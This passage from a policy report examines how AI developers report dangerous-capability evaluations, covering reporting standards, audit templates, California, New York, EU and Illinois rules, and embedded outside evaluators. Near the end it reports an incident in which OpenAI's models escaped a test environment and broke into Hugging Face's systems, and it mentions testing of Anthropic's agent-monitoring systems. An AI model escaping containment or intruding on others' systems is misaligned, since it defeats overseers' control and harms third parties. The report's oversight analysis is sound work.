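Reporting on individual tests was worse. OpenAI's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and Google's 5 of 19. Reporting also varied within a card. OpenAI met 11 criteria for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological risks.

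None of the three companies specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI uses thresholds internally, but neither explained which combination of results would have led to a different verdict. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of such results in advance, which they could depart from if they explained why. That seems a reasonable compromise for companies that want to weigh the evidence as a whole.

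Reed and colleagues all helped write the standard, so they were grading the cards against their own ideas of good reporting. To limit this problem, two of them graded most of the tests independently, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. The sample was also small, with three cards from companies that were already among the most open. Reed and colleagues had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed.

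#### A test format that hid progress

The format of a test can change how two models compare. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as an older model, o1. In the format OpenAI used, a model picks the single correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

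OpenAI had tested both models in the same way, but its comparison still missed a 9-point difference. Reed and colleagues think scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling. The two versions of the test also had slightly different questions, so the format may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 card. But a developer in this position could later publish both models' scores in the new format, much as a company restates its accounts.

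Google's card was weak in a different way because it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models. This showed that the model had improved but not how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing a model only with other models can hide how capable models have become overall, so a developer also needs a fixed reference point.

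### Other reporting templates

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

Under one of their items, evaluators should say whether and when they will repeat the evaluation, and should state obsolescence criteria, the conditions under which readers should stop relying on a result, such as substantial further training of the model. A developer could use the same item to announce in advance the score at which it would retire a test as saturated.

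Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. None gave criteria for when the evaluation would become obsolete. Only seven said what access and resources the evaluators had, and three described how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Even in those three, the details tended to be about people recruited for human baselines rather than the main evaluators. Of 21 governance frameworks from governments and companies, only eight called for disclosures about the integrity of the evaluation process and only two for disclosures about access.

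*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that doesn't depend on developers filling in a form. It collects published results on AI benchmarks of all kinds and puts them into a common format. If two reported scores for the same model on the same measure differ by more than 5%, the software flags the gap and lists any known differences in the set-up. This could expose an unexplained change of method. However, the flag ignores sampling error, so on a small test the gap may be due to chance.

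The software can compare only published results. Of about 50,000 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from just one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% limit in just over half of the 181 groups. Of all results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. Ghosh and colleagues also provide a field for recording that a newer version has replaced a model or benchmark, but it was empty throughout their collection.

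The system is designed only to make gaps visible, without grades or a pass mark. That makes it easier to adopt, but a developer can ignore it without consequence.

#### Advice from governments' AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that test AI. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, covers automated tests of what models can do and builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2.

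The network advises evaluators to make results comparable across models, versions and dates. It says they should always score answers with the same criteria and graders, but can vary the prompts to suit the purpose. If they want to know the most that each model can do, a prompt that suits one model may be unfair to another. Changing the grader needs a stronger justification than changing the prompts, because it changes what a score means, while better prompts may be necessary to measure a new model properly.

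The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends in its guide that evaluators record any changes they make to a test, their reasons, and the effect on the results. Readers need this information to compare two system cards, but the recommendation is about changes evaluators make while preparing a single evaluation, and the guide doesn't cover how to interpret the results. The network also recommends version numbers that distinguish a redesigned test from a minor addition or a bug fix. If developers included these numbers in their system cards, readers would at least know when two scores came from different versions of a test.

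### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to compare the results with those for an earlier model.

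It is stricter about safety frameworks. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. The developer would therefore have to give a reason for rewording a danger threshold, because thresholds belong in the framework. Unless the framework named the test used to judge that threshold, the developer could replace the test without giving a reason.

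SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. This might cover a comparison that hides a change of method. For example, a developer could mislead readers with accurate scores if it wrote that its new model was less dangerous because it scored 40% where the last one scored 60%, but didn't mention that the new test was much harder. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so carelessness might be hard to punish. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that could lose tens of millions from a month's delay.

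New York's RAISE Act builds on California's law and is due to take effect in January 2027. Its best-known addition is a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which does little to help readers compare two models.

#### The European Union's model reports

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring developers to explain changes. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks, and must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold. This requirement resembles the criterion that none of the three cards met in Reed and colleagues' comparison.

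Signatories must update the report if something materially undermines that case. Major progress in evaluation methods can be a reason to update, so a developer may have to reassess a released model when a better test becomes available. For their most capable models, signatories must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update must include a changelog explaining how and why the report has changed. METR (2025) publishes a template safety framework for developers with a section on such updates.

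The changelog covers successive reports on one model. A developer that releases a new model starts a new report and has no general duty to explain how its methods differ from those it used for the previous model. A partial exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The developer can do less work on the new model, but only if it scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and must then compare the two models on the same tests. This requirement doesn't apply to a much more capable model, for which readers most need the comparison.

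The public may also see very little of this reporting. Signatories send the full report to the AI Office and publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Regulators could therefore follow a developer's methods closely while everyone else is still comparing system cards.

#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers, from 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the relevant clause, which calls for "an independent audit of compliance".

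A compliance audit is narrower than an audit of results, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its published framework even if the tests had become easier every year. Accounting auditors, by contrast, must check whether a change of method affects comparisons between years. Illinois could get much of the same benefit if auditors asked developers for a list of changed tests and checked that the public explanation of the changes matched the internal one.

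### Outside reviewers and their terms

Developers mostly decide when to involve outsiders. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". Anthropic's policy requires outside review of some risk reports on models past its threshold for AI research, but Anthropic decides whether a model is past the threshold and how much to leave out of the public version.

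Reviewers can find things that no reader could, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. How much readers can rely on a review depends partly on its terms. If a developer can block publication, the public may see only the favourable reviews, even if the reviewers are honest. A review should therefore state whether the developer could block publication, whether it removed anything, and whether the removals affected the conclusions.

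*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous outside assessments of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. Assessing practices can reveal changes that never appear in a report. For example, an outsider who sees only the final report can't tell whether the evaluators tried three tests and reported one.

#### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, usually in the developer's offices. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts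 AI models. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The companies have since promised more outside scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access too. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. None of these promises establishes what the outsiders may publish.

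Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Each report would include their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations that the developer had not yet acted on. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would say whether anything removed was important to their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own plan for acting on the recommendations. Readers could follow an unresolved problem from quarter to quarter, which is difficult with system cards that start afresh for each model.

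The proposed assessments would cover, at a minimum, how developers monitor their internal AI agents, restrict them and keep them aligned with human intentions. This minimum doesn't include dangerous-capability evaluations, though Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to expand. Adding these evaluations would be valuable because an evaluator with employee-like access could see how long elicitation lasted, which results the developer left out and when it decided to drop a test. The evaluator could also check Anthropic's claim that AI-accelerated research didn't cause its faster progress.

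Evaluators who work this closely with a company may come to share its assumptions or hope to work there later. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods, mainly to protect trade secrets, but a ban on joining the company for a year or two would also help keep evaluators independent. These difficulties are familiar from banking and nuclear power, which already use on-site inspection.

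### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Developers may object that they don't have time for all this. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid asking for significantly more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves. They wrote sample answers, found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and provided a three-page template. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes another template, on the similar principle that reports should be easy to write and shouldn't require tests that need too much computing power.

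This answer works well for anything a developer already knows, such as the number of items in a test, but not for a bridging run, which is an extra test. Standards designed to add as little work as possible will tend to leave out the measurement that readers most need when a method changes. Under McCaslin and colleagues' rule for alternative test conditions, a developer that tried none still gets full credit if it explains why. A standard could treat bridging runs the same way. A developer could then write, for example, that it hadn't repeated a laboratory trial with last year's model because recruiting new volunteers would have taken four months. Readers still wouldn't have the number, but they would know why it was missing.

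Secrecy is a more serious objection in biology and cybersecurity, where detailed descriptions of tests could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit hazardous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then publishes a statement about them. The institute could confirm that a new test is harder than the old one and that last year's model scores lower on it, without revealing any questions. Readers would have to trust the institute, but that is better than trusting only the company whose model is being tested.

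Another concern is that developers will answer every question without giving readers useful information. McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions with specific ones. They ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently checked the answers, rather than whether a card describes how the developer made a test. This makes empty answers harder to write, but not impossible. A developer could state that it would have changed its verdict only if the model had scored 100% on every test, which technically names a condition but would tell readers almost nothing.

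Total scores could make the problem worse if companies competed on them. A card that met 27 of the 28 criteria might fail the only one that mattered for a particular verdict. Publishing the grade for each criterion, with the reasons, as Reed and colleagues did, would be more useful.

Even a complete card can be false. Staufer and colleagues accept that disclosures are hard to verify, and note that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. California's ban on misleading statements allows legal action, but an attorney general would first need evidence that a card was wrong. An embedded evaluator who could compare the card with the company's records would be well placed to find that evidence.
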